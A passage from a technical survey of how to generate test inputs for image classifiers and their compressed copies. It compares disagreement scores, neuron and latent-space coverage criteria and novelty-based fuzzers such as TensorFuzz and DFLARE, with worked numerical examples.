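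With the output score, a median of 8% to 22% of all generated images made the models disagree, depending on the dataset and the type of quantization, compared with 1% to 10% with the activation score. Haj Yahmed and colleagues had worried that the output score would suffer from mode collapse, meaning that the search settles in one high-scoring place and keeps producing near-copies. The average distance between mutations was only about 5% greater with the activation score, a small gain in variety given how many fewer disagreements it produced.

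Search guided by either score beat random sampling of the same mutations, which made the models disagree on about 1% of images at best. The lead came mostly from producing more valid images: roughly 70% of images from the guided search passed the quality check, compared with only 3% to 4% of the random ones. Dividing the median for disagreements by the median for valid images gives a rough disagreement rate among valid images. The guided search led by a factor of 1.1 to 8 on this rate, compared with more than 20 in every case on raw counts.

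Quantization-aware training, which simulates the loss of precision while the network learns, usually preserves accuracy better than quantizing a finished network. Unexpectedly, it produced more disagreements under these distortions in three of the four combinations of network and dataset. Haj Yahmed and colleagues suggest that the method fits the original data too closely to work well on shifted data.

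DiverGet's success rate, the share of seeds that led to at least one disagreement, was on average four times DiffChaser's on these images. The two tools also use different mutations, so we can't tell from this result which score is better.

### An example with three labels

Suppose an original model f and its compressed copy g each assign an image one of three labels, and a search must select one of two mutated images.

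- For image A, both models return [0.46, 0.44, 0.10].
- For image B, f returns [0.98, 0.01, 0.01] and g returns [0.70, 0.15, 0.15].

The models agree on the first label for both image A and image B. Image A is very close to a label change but shows no difference between the models. Image B shows a large difference but is far from a label change. The calculations below set λ₁ to 1 and leave out the neuron terms.

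| Score | Image A | Image B | Preferred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 probability gap | 0 | 0.28 | B |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.085 | B |
| DeepXplore, lowering g's confidence | 0 | 0.28 | B |
| k-uncertainty with k = 1 (lower is better) | 0.04 on both models | 4.58 on f, 1.54 on g | A |
| DLFuzz on f alone, with k = 2 | 0.08 | −0.96 | A |

Which image DeepXplore scores higher depends on which model it happens to pick. If it tries to lower f's confidence instead, image B scores −0.28, below image A. The table omits DiverGet's activation score because the outputs alone don't determine it.

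Neither preference is always right. A tiny further change to image A might leave f's output at [0.46, 0.44, 0.10] and move g's to [0.44, 0.46, 0.10]. The labels would then differ, making the image a triggering input, but its Jensen–Shannon divergence would be only about 0.0002. Image B's divergence is several hundred times larger, even though the models agree on its label.

Let the margin m_f be the probability that f gives to the first label minus the probability it gives to the second, and let m_g be the same difference for g. The models choose different labels from this pair when m_f and m_g have opposite signs, so the distance between the margins must be larger than the absolute value of either one. Image A has margins of 0.02, so a very small difference between the models is enough. Image B has margins of 0.97 and 0.55, and their difference of 0.42 is too small.

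Maximizing a divergence score increases the difference between the models, while maximizing an uncertainty score reduces the margin. Uncertainty is likely to work well when compression has shifted the boundary slightly everywhere, because almost any near-tie is then close to a disagreement. Divergence works better when compression has seriously damaged the model in a few places, because it can detect that damage while both models are still confident.

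### Why adversarial examples seldom make the models disagree

The strip between two boundaries also explains why so few adversarial examples were triggering inputs in the preliminary test by Tian and colleagues, an average of 18.6 in 10,000. An adversarial attack pushes an image across one model's boundary, and its objective has no term to keep the image from crossing the other's. When the boundaries almost coincide, an image that crosses one has usually crossed both, and the two models give the same wrong answer.

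Xie and colleagues point out that each input DiffChaser finds that makes the models disagree is also an adversarial example for at least one of them, since at least one must have misclassified it. This holds as long as the image has kept the seed's label. Inputs that trigger disagreement are therefore mostly a small subset of adversarial examples, and an attack on one model isn't designed to find that subset.

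The average combines the two attacks, FGSM and CW. FGSM takes one step of fixed size and can easily overshoot a thin strip. CW searches for the smallest change that works, so it may end nearer to the boundary. Compression that moves the boundary further would probably also raise the count.

### What a disagreement proves

If an image has exactly one correct label, two models that label it differently can't both be right. It is often doubtful that an image near a decision boundary has only one correct label, because an image that is hard for a model to classify may also be hard for a person. Haj Yahmed and colleagues argue that disagreements on ambiguous images are of little interest, since any loss of numerical precision will change the label of some images whose top two classes are nearly tied. An experiment in *DiffChaser* supports their argument. Xie and colleagues converted three networks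 for use on phones without quantizing them, so the behaviour should have stayed the same. DiffChaser still found disagreements for 4% to 18% of seeds after conversion to TensorFlow Lite, and for 85% to 100% after conversion to Core ML, Apple's equivalent. Xie and colleagues suspect implementation or platform differences, such as how iOS and Ubuntu handle floating-point numbers.

If a capable search can find inputs on which even two supposedly identical models disagree, then a single disagreement is weak evidence that compression has harmed a model. Haj Yahmed and colleagues address this by restricting mutations to distortions that occur in practice and measuring the share of generated images that cause a disagreement. Developers can use that share to compare two quantization methods even when the search has a success rate near 100% on both. If a developer needs an exact copy, a disagreement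 counts as a failure even when the correct output is unclear.

A more serious weakness is that comparing outputs can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. *DeepXplore* acknowledges this but considers it a minor problem in practice because most networks are built and trained independently. That is plausible for products from competing companies, but less convincing for the three digit-recognition networks in its own experiments, which are variants of one design trained on the same 60,000 images.

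A compressed model isn't independent of its original, so the two can make the same errors. In the adversarial test, if each of the 10,000 examples did fool the model it was made for, the other model gave the same wrong label in more than 99.8% of cases. A tester relying on disagreement would have missed all of those errors. Errors in ordinary use may be shared less often, since attacks are an extreme case, but passing a differential test shows only that a compressed model resembles its original.

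A disagreement also does not show which model is wrong. With three or more models, a majority vote gives a provisional answer, and *DeepXplore* uses majority voting to label its generated inputs for retraining. The vote gives the wrong answer when the model in the minority is right, and two models that disagree have no majority.

The seed's label can also show which model is wrong when the two disagree. Haj Yahmed and colleagues use only seeds that the original model classifies correctly, so the seed's label identifies the model at fault if the mutation has preserved it. But a tester who trusts that label can check both models against it directly, which also catches the errors they share. Disagreement is then not needed as the oracle, although a score based on it can still guide the search towards images on which the models disagree.

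## Coverage scores computed from inside the network

A tester with a single network has no second output to compare, but can still observe how each input activates the hidden neurons. Coverage criteria measure this internal activity, which can differ considerably between two images even when the network gives them almost the same output probabilities.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a template that fits most of these criteria. The tester splits the network into a set U of units, such as single neurons or whole layers, and chooses a rule φ for how thoroughly a set of inputs T has exercised each unit u. Coverage is the average over the units:

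coverage(T) = (1/|U|) Σᵤ φ(u, T).

Usually φ is 1 if some input has covered the unit and 0 otherwise. If T is the set of inputs recorded so far, the gain from a mutated image x is coverage(T ∪ {x}) − coverage(T).

### Criteria for single neurons

Neuron coverage uses one threshold t for the whole network. Writing fₙ(x) for the output of neuron n and N for the set of neurons,

NC(T) = |{n : fₙ(x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

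The threshold is usually zero or a small positive number. With a threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0.51 and 50 count the same, and a neuron with an output just below 0.5 counts as inactive. Yuan, Pang and Wang object in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) that such a neuron can still affect the prediction, whereas a line of code that never runs has no effect on the result.

*DeepGauge* (2018) introduced finer criteria based on each neuron's usual range. The tester runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest output of every neuron, lowₙ and highₙ. With k equal sections in each range, k-multisection neuron coverage is

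KMNC(T) = Σₙ (sections of n that T reaches) / (k · |N|).

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a stricter definition that counts a neuron only when the inputs have reached all of its sections. A neuron with nine of its ten sections covered adds 0.9 under the looser definition and 0 under the stricter one, so published percentages aren't always comparable.

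Two other criteria from *DeepGauge* count outputs outside the usual range. Let H be the number of neurons that some input drives above highₙ, and L the number that some input drives below lowₙ. Then

- neuron boundary coverage is NBC(T) = (H + L) / (2|N|);
- strong neuron activation coverage is SNAC(T) = H / |N|.

The training data always score zero on both criteria because they set each neuron's range. A single unusual training image can therefore widen a neuron's range and make the criteria harder to satisfy for every later input.

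A related criterion, top-k neuron coverage, counts a neuron as covered if its output is among the k largest in its layer for at least one input. It requires no training data.

### An example with four neurons

Suppose a network has four neurons, and each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data. The search has recorded one seed and must choose between two mutations of it.

| Neuron | Seed | Image A | Image B |
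|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Image A slightly raises the activations of three neurons, and image B raises the activation of one neuron a lot. With k = 2, each neuron's activation range is split into two sections at 0.5. With k = 4, it is split into four sections, each 0.25 wide.

| Criterion | Seed alone | Seed and A | Seed and B | Larger gain |
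|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.2 | 25% | 100% | 50% | A |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% | B |
| k-multisection, k = 2 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | B |
| k-multisection, k = 4 | 25% | 43.75% | 31.25% | A |

Both criteria reverse their ranking of the two images when the setting changes. The definitions don't specify which setting is right, and neither image has yet exposed an error.

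The seed, image A and image B would all have the same k-multisection coverage if the tester scored each one alone, because each puts every neuron's output in exactly one section. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost any single input does this, so the criterion can rank images only by the coverage they add to a set.

If image B had driven neuron 1 to 1.2 instead of 0.8, that value would have been outside the neuron's usual range. It would have added nothing to k-multisection coverage, but it would have raised boundary coverage from 0 to 12.5% and strong activation coverage from 0 to 25%.

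The same reversals happen with real networks. Yuan and colleagues tested a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They compared its 17,500 test reviews with an equally large set made by shuffling the words of only 100 reviews, and measured how much each set added to the coverage of the training data. With a threshold of 0.75, the real reviews added 2.19 percentage points of neuron coverage and the shuffled ones added 1.00. With a threshold of 0.25, the shuffled reviews added more, at 0.018 points compared with 0.012. For k-multisection coverage, the real reviews added more than the shuffled ones with k = 10 but less with k = 100. Yuan and colleagues complain that earlier work offers hardly any guidance on choosing these settings.

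### Saturation

A unit can be newly covered only once, so the gain from each new image shrinks as the search proceeds. Once nearly every reachable unit is covered, all mutations score the same and the criterion no longer guides the search. A fuzzer that keeps only images with new coverage then discards every harmless mutation and continues to mutate its old collection, much as an unguided tool would. The tree search by Demir and colleagues had this problem on LeNet-1.

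Neuron coverage saturates quickly because a single image can cover thousands of neurons. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, cite experiments that reached 100% coverage with only a few inputs. According to *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), the finer criteria in *DeepGauge* were a response to this weakness. An image can reach at most one section per neuron, so full k-multisection coverage takes at least k images. Yuan and colleagues tested a version of ResNet50 with 26,570 neurons, which has more than 26 million sections to cover when k = 1,000.

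Very fine sections cause the opposite problem. Early in a search, almost any change to an image moves some neuron into an unvisited section, so nearly every mutation is rewarded. Xie and colleagues note that many of these inputs trigger very similar decisions. A useful setting must leave enough units uncovered for the search to continue without rewarding trivial changes, and the right balance changes as the collection grows.

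Coverage eventually stops rising even with fine-grained criteria. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) ran a fuzzer with seven criteria on four image datasets and reported that coverage had saturated in every configuration by 15,000 iterations.

### Paths through the network

Criteria that count neurons one at a time don't measure how neurons work together to produce a label. Xie and colleagues designed neuron path coverage (NPC) to count distinct paths through the network that lead to a label, as path coverage counts execution paths in ordinary code.

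Xie and colleagues first find the neurons responsible for a decision using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the output g(x) for the predicted label and distributes it backwards, giving each neuron a relevance score. The scores in each layer add up to g(x). A positive score means that the neuron supported the label, and a negative score means that it counted against the label. The critical decision path consists of the most relevant neurons in each layer, added in descending order of relevance until the sum of their scores exceeds α · g(x).

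Suppose g(x) = 10 and one layer has relevance scores of 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1. With α = 0.7, the total must exceed 7, so the path includes the first two neurons. With α = 1, it must exceed 10, so the path includes all four neurons with positive scores.

The tester extracts a path for every training example, groups the paths for each label into k clusters, and merges each cluster into one "abstract" path. A parameter β removes neurons that appear in too few of the cluster's paths. For a new input, the tool compares the critical neurons s in each layer with the neurons ŝ in each abstract path for the predicted label, using the Jaccard similarity

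J = |s ∩ ŝ| / |s ∪ ŝ|.

This number lies between 0 and 1, and the tool assigns it to one of m equal buckets. The structure-based version of the criterion is the share of all buckets that the test set has reached:

SNPC(T) = (buckets reached) / (labels × k × layers × m).

An activation-based version, ANPC, uses distances instead of similarities. In each cluster, it finds the training example whose path is most similar to the new input's, then measures the distance between the two inputs' activations along the abstract path.

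Xie and colleagues tested whether the paths matter by setting the neurons in them to zero. On VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, paths with α = 0.9 contained an average of 17.9% of the neurons in each layer. Zeroing them changed the predicted label for every training image, while zeroing all the other neurons changed it for only 0.1%. The result was weaker on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the paths contained 41% of the neurons even with α = 0.7, and zeroing the rest still changed 12.5% of the labels. These results support the claim that a path identifies what a decision depends on, but they don't show that an unfamiliar path is likely to lead to a wrong answer, which a tester needs a score to indicate.

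Causality-aware coverage also measures connections between layers. Ren and colleagues describe the network as a graph with a set of edges E between neurons in adjacent layers. The criterion is based on which of these edges have a detectable effect on the test inputs. Coverage is |E ∩ Ê| / |E|, where Ê is the set of edges recovered from the data.

To test the edge from neuron u to neuron v, the tool has to allow for the other neurons w₁, w₂, … that feed v, since some of them may rise and fall with u. It calculates each one's share of the total covariance with u,

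aᵢ = |cov(wᵢ, u)| / Σⱼ |cov(wⱼ, u)|,

multiplies wᵢ by 1 − aᵢ, and recomputes v. If a statistical test finds that u and the recomputed v are still dependent, the edge counts as covered. Such a test needs many inputs, so the criterion is easier to apply to a finished test set than to one mutated image at a time.

### Spread and correlation within a layer

Yuan and colleagues avoid thresholds and sections altogether. Their criterion, neural coverage (NLC), measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary. For one neuron this is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a layer with m neurons, they take the covariance of every pair, which measures how far two neurons' outputs vary together, and average the absolute values. Adding up the layers gives

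NLC = Σ_layers (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|.

The terms with i = j are the variances of the individual neurons.

NLC can detect changes that threshold criteria miss. In one illustration by Yuan and colleagues, a few unusual outputs fall in a sparse region but inside every neuron's usual range. The boundary scores therefore don't rise, but the sum of absolute covariances rises from 13.2 to 13.4. A new cluster of outputs raises it to 14.6.

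Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that the sum also discards much of the information in the covariances. They compare two layers, each with three neurons that all have a variance of 4. In the first layer, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 have a nonzero covariance, which is 2. Each covariance appears twice in the matrix, so the absolute values add up to 16 for both layers, and NLC gives them the same score.

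Kim and colleagues propose the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume the outputs occupy. It equals 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. The determinant takes longer to compute, and it is zero until the test set contains more inputs than the layer has neurons, because fewer points can't fill the space. It therefore couldn't guide a search at the start.

Because NLC adds up the layers, one layer can also dominate the total, as Kim and colleagues confirmed by experiment. Variance grows with the square of the outputs, so a layer whose outputs are ten times as large contributes a hundred times as much. That scale may have nothing to do with what the network computes. In a network of ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, a developer could multiply one layer's weights and biases by ten and divide the next layer's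 incoming weights by ten. Every prediction would stay the same, but the first layer's contribution to NLC would grow a hundredfold. The k-multisection score wouldn't change, because each neuron's recorded range would grow along with its outputs.

### Why variance can fall when an input is added

Adding a test input never lowers a threshold-based coverage score, because whatever earlier inputs covered stays covered. It can lower a variance-based score, because variance is an average of squared distances from the mean and falls when the new value is close enough to the mean.

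Suppose a neuron has produced n outputs with mean μ and variance σ², and a new input produces the output μ + d. The new mean is μ + d/(n + 1), and the new variance is

σ²_new = n/(n + 1) · σ² + n/(n + 1)² · d².

The first term is smaller than the old variance by σ²/(n + 1). The second is the contribution of the new output. The variance therefore falls when

n · d² / (n + 1)² < σ² / (n + 1),

which simplifies to

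|d| < σ √((n + 1)/n).

Ren and colleagues print this condition with the fraction inverted, as n/(n + 1), which makes the limit too small.

In an example from Kim and colleagues, a neuron has produced +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Two more inputs, producing +5 and −5, reduce the variance to 62.5, although the larger test set exercises everything the smaller one did. The formula shows that even an output higher than any the neuron has produced can lower the variance. With n = 2 and σ = 10, the limit is about 12.2, so adding an output of 11 to the first two would lower the variance to 93.6.

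With many inputs, the limit approaches one standard deviation. If a neuron's outputs follow a bell curve, about 68% of ordinary new inputs will lower its variance. The covariances can shrink in the same way, so the score can fall. Ren and colleagues observed this in language models: adding adversarial texts to the test set lowered plain NLC in every case they tried.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and update the score only when an input would increase it, so the result depends on the order of the inputs. In the example, if +10 and −10 come first, the tool rejects the other two and the score ends at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the tool accepts all four and the score ends at 62.5. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by as much as 10.42%.

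NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues argue that these defects disqualify NLC as a coverage criterion, but accept that it could still guide the generation of inputs. That distinction seems fair, because the order of inputs in a fuzzing run is partly random anyway and the search only has to compare the scores of mutations. However, the update rule is a problem for guidance too, because it gives no credit for new behaviour near the average.

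### Surprise coverage

The criteria so far mostly give higher scores to more varied sets of inputs. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) argues that variety is more useful when measured against the training data, because a network is more likely to fail on inputs unlike that data. The tester chooses one layer and treats the layer's outputs for an input x as a vector a(x), often called a latent vector. Three scores measure how unusual this vector is.

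The likelihood-based score is −log p(a(x)), where p is a density made by placing a small bell curve on each training vector and averaging the curves. The score is high when few training vectors are near a(x).

The distance-based score is a ratio. Let x₁ be the training example nearest to x among those with the same predicted label, and let x₂ be the example nearest to x₁ among those with any other label. All distances are between latent vectors:

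DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(x₁)‖ / ‖a(x₁) − a(x₂)‖.

A value of 0.5 means the input is half as far from its nearest neighbour as that neighbour is from another class. The division corrects for how close the classes are in that part of the layer.

The Mahalanobis score compares the input with the whole distribution of its predicted class. With class mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

MDSA(x) = (a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ).

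Suppose the class has a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, with no correlation. An input 2 units from the mean scores 1 if it lies in the first direction and 4 if it lies in the second. The input in the second direction is more surprising because the class varies less in that direction.

To turn any of these scores into coverage, the tester chooses an upper bound U, divides the interval from 0 to U into buckets, and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one input. The resulting criteria are called LSC, DSC and MDSC. A test set gets full coverage only if it includes familiar, moderately unusual and very unusual inputs. Inputs with scores above U do not increase coverage.

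Vekariya and colleagues use the scores differently to guide a search. Their fuzzer keeps a mutated image when its surprise score is higher than its parent's, whether or not it reaches a new bucket. The search therefore always moves away from the training data and doesn't aim to fill the buckets in between. Unlike the gain in coverage defined at the start, this comparison doesn't require a record of what earlier inputs covered.

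### Latent space class dispersion

*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) simplifies the idea further. The criterion, LSCD, uses only the centroid cᵢ of each class, which is the mean latent vector of that class's training examples. For the test inputs Tᵢ whose correct label is i,

LSCDᵢ(T) = (1/|Tᵢ|) Σ ‖a(x) − cᵢ‖, summed over x in Tᵢ,

and the overall score is the average over all classes. If the test set scores about the same as the training data, the test inputs are probably exploring only regions that the network already knows. A much higher score means that many inputs lie outside those regions.

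LSCD is also an average, so adding a typical image lowers it. If two inputs lie 4 and 6 units from their centroid, the mean distance is 5, and a third input at a distance of 2 lowers it to 4. Vekariya and colleagues' fuzzer avoids this by comparing a mutated image's own distance with its parent's.

A large distance doesn't show that an image is a good test. LSCD has no correction for direction, so it treats the two equally distant inputs in the Mahalanobis example alike. An image that blur or noise has made unreadable may also land far from every centroid, and LSCD and the surprise scores would then reward the search for producing invalid inputs.

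### Access and cost

| Criterion | What it reads for each input | What it needs from the training data | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Every neuron's output | Nothing | Threshold t |
| k-multisection | Every neuron's output | Lowest and highest output of each neuron | k |
| Neuron boundary, strong activation | Every neuron's output | Lowest and highest output of each neuron | None |
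| NPC | Neuron outputs, weights and relevance scores | Clustered decision paths for each label | α, β, clusters, buckets |
| NLC | Every neuron's output | Nothing (starting covariances optional) | None |
| Causality-aware | Outputs of selected layers and the connections between them | Nothing | Layers, statistical test |
| LSC | One layer | A density estimate from the training vectors | Layer, U, buckets |
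| DSC | One layer and the predicted label | All training vectors | Layer, U, buckets |
| MDSC | One layer and the predicted label | Mean and covariance matrix for each class | Layer, U, buckets |
| LSCD | One layer and the correct label | Centroid of each class | Layer |

NPC requires the most access to the network, because relevance propagation uses the weights. The labels "white-box" and "grey-box" don't help much in comparing the other scores. Yuan and colleagues call neuron coverage grey-box because it needs only neuron outputs, while Vekariya and colleagues call it white-box because it needs every neuron's output.

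How much memory and computation a criterion needs depends on what it stores. Neuron coverage needs one yes-or-no entry per neuron, and k-multisection coverage needs k entries per neuron plus the neuron's upper and lower limits. NLC stores a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer, so a layer of 4,096 neurons needs nearly 17 million numbers. MDSC keeps such a matrix for each class. With 1,000 classes and four bytes per number, that layer would require about 67 gigabytes. DSC and LSC avoid the matrices but compare each new input with the stored training vectors, which becomes very slow with a million training images. Yuan and colleagues left DSC and MDSC out of their ImageNet experiments for these reasons.

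Computing coverage scores is slow partly because of inefficient code. Yuan and colleagues found that most of the published code processed neurons in loops, and made it over 100 times faster by rewriting the calculations as matrix operations.

Choosing a small layer also reduces computation time. Vekariya and colleagues compute all their latent-space scores from the final layer, which has one output per label, or 10 to 100 outputs on their datasets. With this layer, LSC, MDSC and LSCD took far less time than the criteria that check every neuron. A tester who has the training data to build the profile could use these scores on a deployed model that exposes only its final-layer outputs. However, scores from the final layer measure very little of the network's internal activity. Two images that activate the earlier layers differently get identical scores if they have the same correct label and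 produce the same final outputs.

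## Scores that reward output probabilities not seen before

A testing tool can detect new behaviour by storing the vector that each earlier input produced and measuring the distance from a new input's vector to the nearest stored one. This doesn't require dividing the network into neurons, sections or paths. The vector can hold activations from inside the network or just the output probabilities, so the novelty score can also guide a search on a compressed model that returns only output probabilities.

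### Novelty as distance from the nearest neighbour

For each mutated input x, TensorFuzz reads a vector of activations a(x) and looks up the closest vector a(y) in its store. It adds x to the collection if

‖a(x) − a(y)‖ > L,

where the left side is the ordinary straight-line distance and L is a limit fixed in advance. Suppose the vector has just two numbers, the store holds (2, 1) and (5, 5), and L = 1. An input that produces (2.3, 1.4) is 0.5 away from (2, 1), so the tool discards it. An input that produces (3.2, 2.6) is 2 away from its nearest neighbour and joins the collection, where later rounds can mutate it further.

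Odena and Goodfellow considered a simpler rule that counts every activation vector as new unless it exactly matches an earlier one. They rejected it because nearly every mutation would then count as progress.

Choosing L raises the same difficulty as choosing the number of sections in k-multisection coverage. If L is large, the store soon covers every region that mutations can reach and no further input counts as new, while if L is very small, almost every input does. Odena and Goodfellow also treat the choice of activations as something to tune, and report that the logits, or the layer just before them, are often sufficient.

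An output can be new when measured by its logits but not by its probabilities. Adding 1 to all ten logits of a digit classifier moves the logit vector by √10, or about 3.2, but leaves every probability unchanged. Probabilities also barely change when a network is already very confident. With two labels, the logits (10, 0) and (20, 0) are 10 apart, but the probability vectors they produce are less than 0.0001 apart. A tool that tracks logits can therefore detect changes in a confident network's output that a tool restricted to probabilities can't.

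Comparing each new vector with every stored one gets slower as the store grows, so TensorFuzz uses FLANN, a library that finds approximate nearest neighbours quickly. FLANN sometimes returns a vector farther away than the true nearest neighbour, so TensorFuzz may keep an input it should have discarded. Odena and Goodfellow suggest a faster data structure, a distance-sensitive Bloom filter, which would instead sometimes treat new behaviour as old. Some networks return slightly different numbers when they process the same input twice. If the difference is large enough to count as new, TensorFuzz stores the input twice.

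### What TensorFuzz found

Odena and Goodfellow got their clearest result from a digit classifier with a planted numerical error. In each of ten runs, TensorFuzz found an image that produced a value that was not a number (NaN). Random search found none in ten trials of 100,000 samples each. A gradient-based search would have had trouble here because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary output is to NaN.

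Rewarding novelty may be particularly effective at finding numerical errors like this one. These errors often occur at extreme values, such as when a program takes the logarithm of a probability that it has rounded to zero. A search that keeps moving away from familiar activations is likely to reach such values eventually. But because Odena and Goodfellow added the fault themselves, the experiment can't measure how often these faults occur in real classifiers.

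The second experiment compared a digit classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy whose weights and activations were all cut to 16 bits. The two gave the same label for all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz mutated test images with white noise, keeping every pixel within 0.4 of its original value, and found a disagreement for 70% of the images it tried. Random search found none with the same number of mutations.

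The novelty test in this experiment used activations from the 32-bit model only. TensorFuzz compared the two models when it checked for a disagreement, but its score did not reward inputs for increasing the difference between them. The search still found disagreements fairly often, probably because unfamiliar activations include those near a decision boundary, where a small loss of precision can change the label.

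The 70% success rate is less impressive given how much the images could change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.4 lets every pixel change by up to 102 of 255 grey levels. Odena and Goodfellow believe that nearly all images within the limit still have a clear class, but they report no human check. They also plot only ten runs and don't state how many images the 70% is based on. When DiffChaser's developers ran TensorFuzz on other networks, it succeeded on at most 40% of seeds.

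It is also unclear how much of TensorFuzz's lead over random search came from the novelty rule. TensorFuzz mutates images it has already mutated, so they can move steadily away from the seeds. Odena and Goodfellow describe the baseline only as random search. If the baseline always returned to the original seeds, the comparison measured the combined effect of accumulating mutations and the novelty rule.

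A third experiment applied TensorFuzz to a small language model that writes text one character at a time. The fuzzer inserted, deleted or replaced characters in the opening text and used the model's internal state after reading that text as the activation vector. It searched for openings that made the model repeat a word too often or output one of ten forbidden words. After 24 hours, both TensorFuzz and random search had made the model repeat words too often, but TensorFuzz had made it output six of the forbidden words and random search one. Each method ran only once, so luck may account for part of the gap. A 2019 version of the work, by Odena, Goodfellow, Catherine Olsson and David Andersen, combines the fuzzer with property-based testing. The tester states a rule that every output must obey, and the tool looks for inputs that break it.

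### BRINC's distance test on probability vectors

*Black Boxes, White Noise* (Farmahinifarahani and Lopes, 2023) applies a similar distance test to the output probabilities alone. Its algorithm, BRINC, generates inputs for checking whether two classifiers do the same job when no test data is available. An investigator might need to check this if one company appears to have copied another's model.

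One way to compare two classifiers is to feed both the same random numbers and count how often their labels match. But classifiers tend to give random inputs some labels far more often than others. One digit classifier labelled random images "5" far more often than anything else, and hardly ever "0" or "8". Two classifiers with skewed outputs like these could agree very often or almost never for reasons unrelated to what they learned.

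BRINC corrects this by building a set of inputs that the reference model classifies evenly across its labels. It starts with a few inputs that cover every label, then picks one from the label that is currently rarest and replaces 5% of its values (about 39 pixels in a 28 × 28 digit image) with random numbers. It keeps the new input only if the reference model assigns it that rarest label and the input's probability vector is more than a set distance (0.001 is suggested) from every vector already in the set. The algorithm draws its random numbers from three ranges in turn, and stops using a range after about 300 failures in a row or once it has 500 or 1,000 new inputs.

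A distance of 0.001 is very small. Moving probability q from one label to another moves the vector by √2 · q, so a shift of just over 0.0007 makes an output count as new. For example, an output passes the test if its top two probabilities change from 0.900 and 0.070 to 0.899 and 0.071. With only two labels, the set could hold at most 1,415 vectors, and with ten labels it could hold vastly more. The test therefore mainly removes repeated outputs on which the model is almost certain, because those vectors cluster near a probability of 1.

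In 1,037 comparisons involving classifiers from the code-sharing site GitHub, label matching on BRINC's inputs found 76% of the similar pairs with a precision of 99%, meaning that 99% of the pairs it identified as similar really were. Spearman correlation, which compares how two models rank the inputs by the probability of each label, found 91% with the same precision, using plain random numbers as inputs. BRINC's inputs helped most when the models' designs differed. When Farmahinifarahani and Lopes compared a convolutional digit classifier with other models, nearly all of different designs, label matching found 12 of the 41 similar models, and the two correlation measures they tried found none.

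These results don't show what the distance test contributed, because every BRINC set was also balanced across labels. They also don't show whether BRINC finds errors, since its inputs look like noise and have no correct label.

### How DFLARE searches using outputs alone

DFLARE combines novelty with a direct comparison of two models. Tian and colleagues released it in 2021 and published the final paper in 2023. The tool uses only the probability vectors that the original model f and the compressed model g return. For each seed, it follows the usual generation loop, keeping one current best image and replacing it when a mutated image scores at least as high. It chooses the first mutation operator at random and each later one based on how well the operators have worked so far.

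The score has two parts. With p_f(x) and p_g(x) as the two top-1 probabilities,

D(x) = |p_f(x) − p_g(x)|.

The novelty part, O(x), is 1 if the pair of vectors (f(x), g(x)) isn't close to any pair recorded so far, and 0 if it is. The full score is

H(x) = D(x)/δ + O(x), with δ = 0.001.

Dividing by δ makes D count for much more than O. A difference of 0.05 between the models adds 50 points, while novelty adds at most 1. Novelty can therefore change the decision only when two images have D values within about 0.001 of each other.

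Suppose the current best image has D = 0.0500 and O = 0, giving H = 50. A new image with D = 0.0495 and O = 1 scores 49.5 + 1 = 50.5, so the tool keeps it even though the models' outputs differ slightly less. A new image with D = 0.0480 and O = 1 scores 48 + 1 = 49, so the tool rejects it. The drop in D lowers the score by 2 points, and novelty adds only 1.

Tian and colleagues explain the novelty term by analogy with ordinary software. They argue that an unfamiliar output suggests the model has entered an unfamiliar internal state. They use the probability vector as a proxy for that state because compressed models don't expose their activations. The proxy is rough, because a network can produce nearly the same output from very different activations.

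Another possible explanation is the position of decision boundaries. On many test images both models are almost certain, so D is close to zero and barely changes when the image does. Probability vectors unlike the earlier ones must then show less certainty, so looking for them moves the search towards a boundary, where DiffChaser also searches with its k-uncertainty score. However, DFLARE doesn't accept a smaller D to get closer to a boundary. An image with D = 0.02 can't replace a current best with D = 0.05, even if both models are nearly tied between classes on it.

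| Tool | Vector it compares | How close counts as old | What novelty does |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | Activations of one model, often its logits | Within L, which needs tuning | Adds the input to the collection |
| BRINC | Probabilities from the reference model | Within 0.001 (suggested) | Adds the input to the set, if it also has the rarest label |
| DFLARE | Probabilities from both models | Value not stated in the paper | Adds 1 point to the score |

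TensorFuzz stores a vector only when it counts as new, so the stored vectors stay well apart, whereas DFLARE records the outputs for every image it generates, including those it rejects. Tian and colleagues describe this record as part of the search from a single seed. A typical search generates only about 25 images, so DFLARE's score measures newness against a short recent history. For the lookup, Tian's public code repository lists pyflann, a Python interface to FLANN, among its requirements.

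### When a small step backwards is allowed

In the worked example, the current best image had O = 0. Whether this is usual depends on whether the tool recomputes O for the current best at each comparison. An image may well have been new when the tool accepted it, but its own vectors are in the record by the next comparison, so recomputing O gives 0. If the tool stores the original score instead, O stays at 1 and the current best in the example would have H = 51.

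The tool keeps a new image x in place of the current best b when

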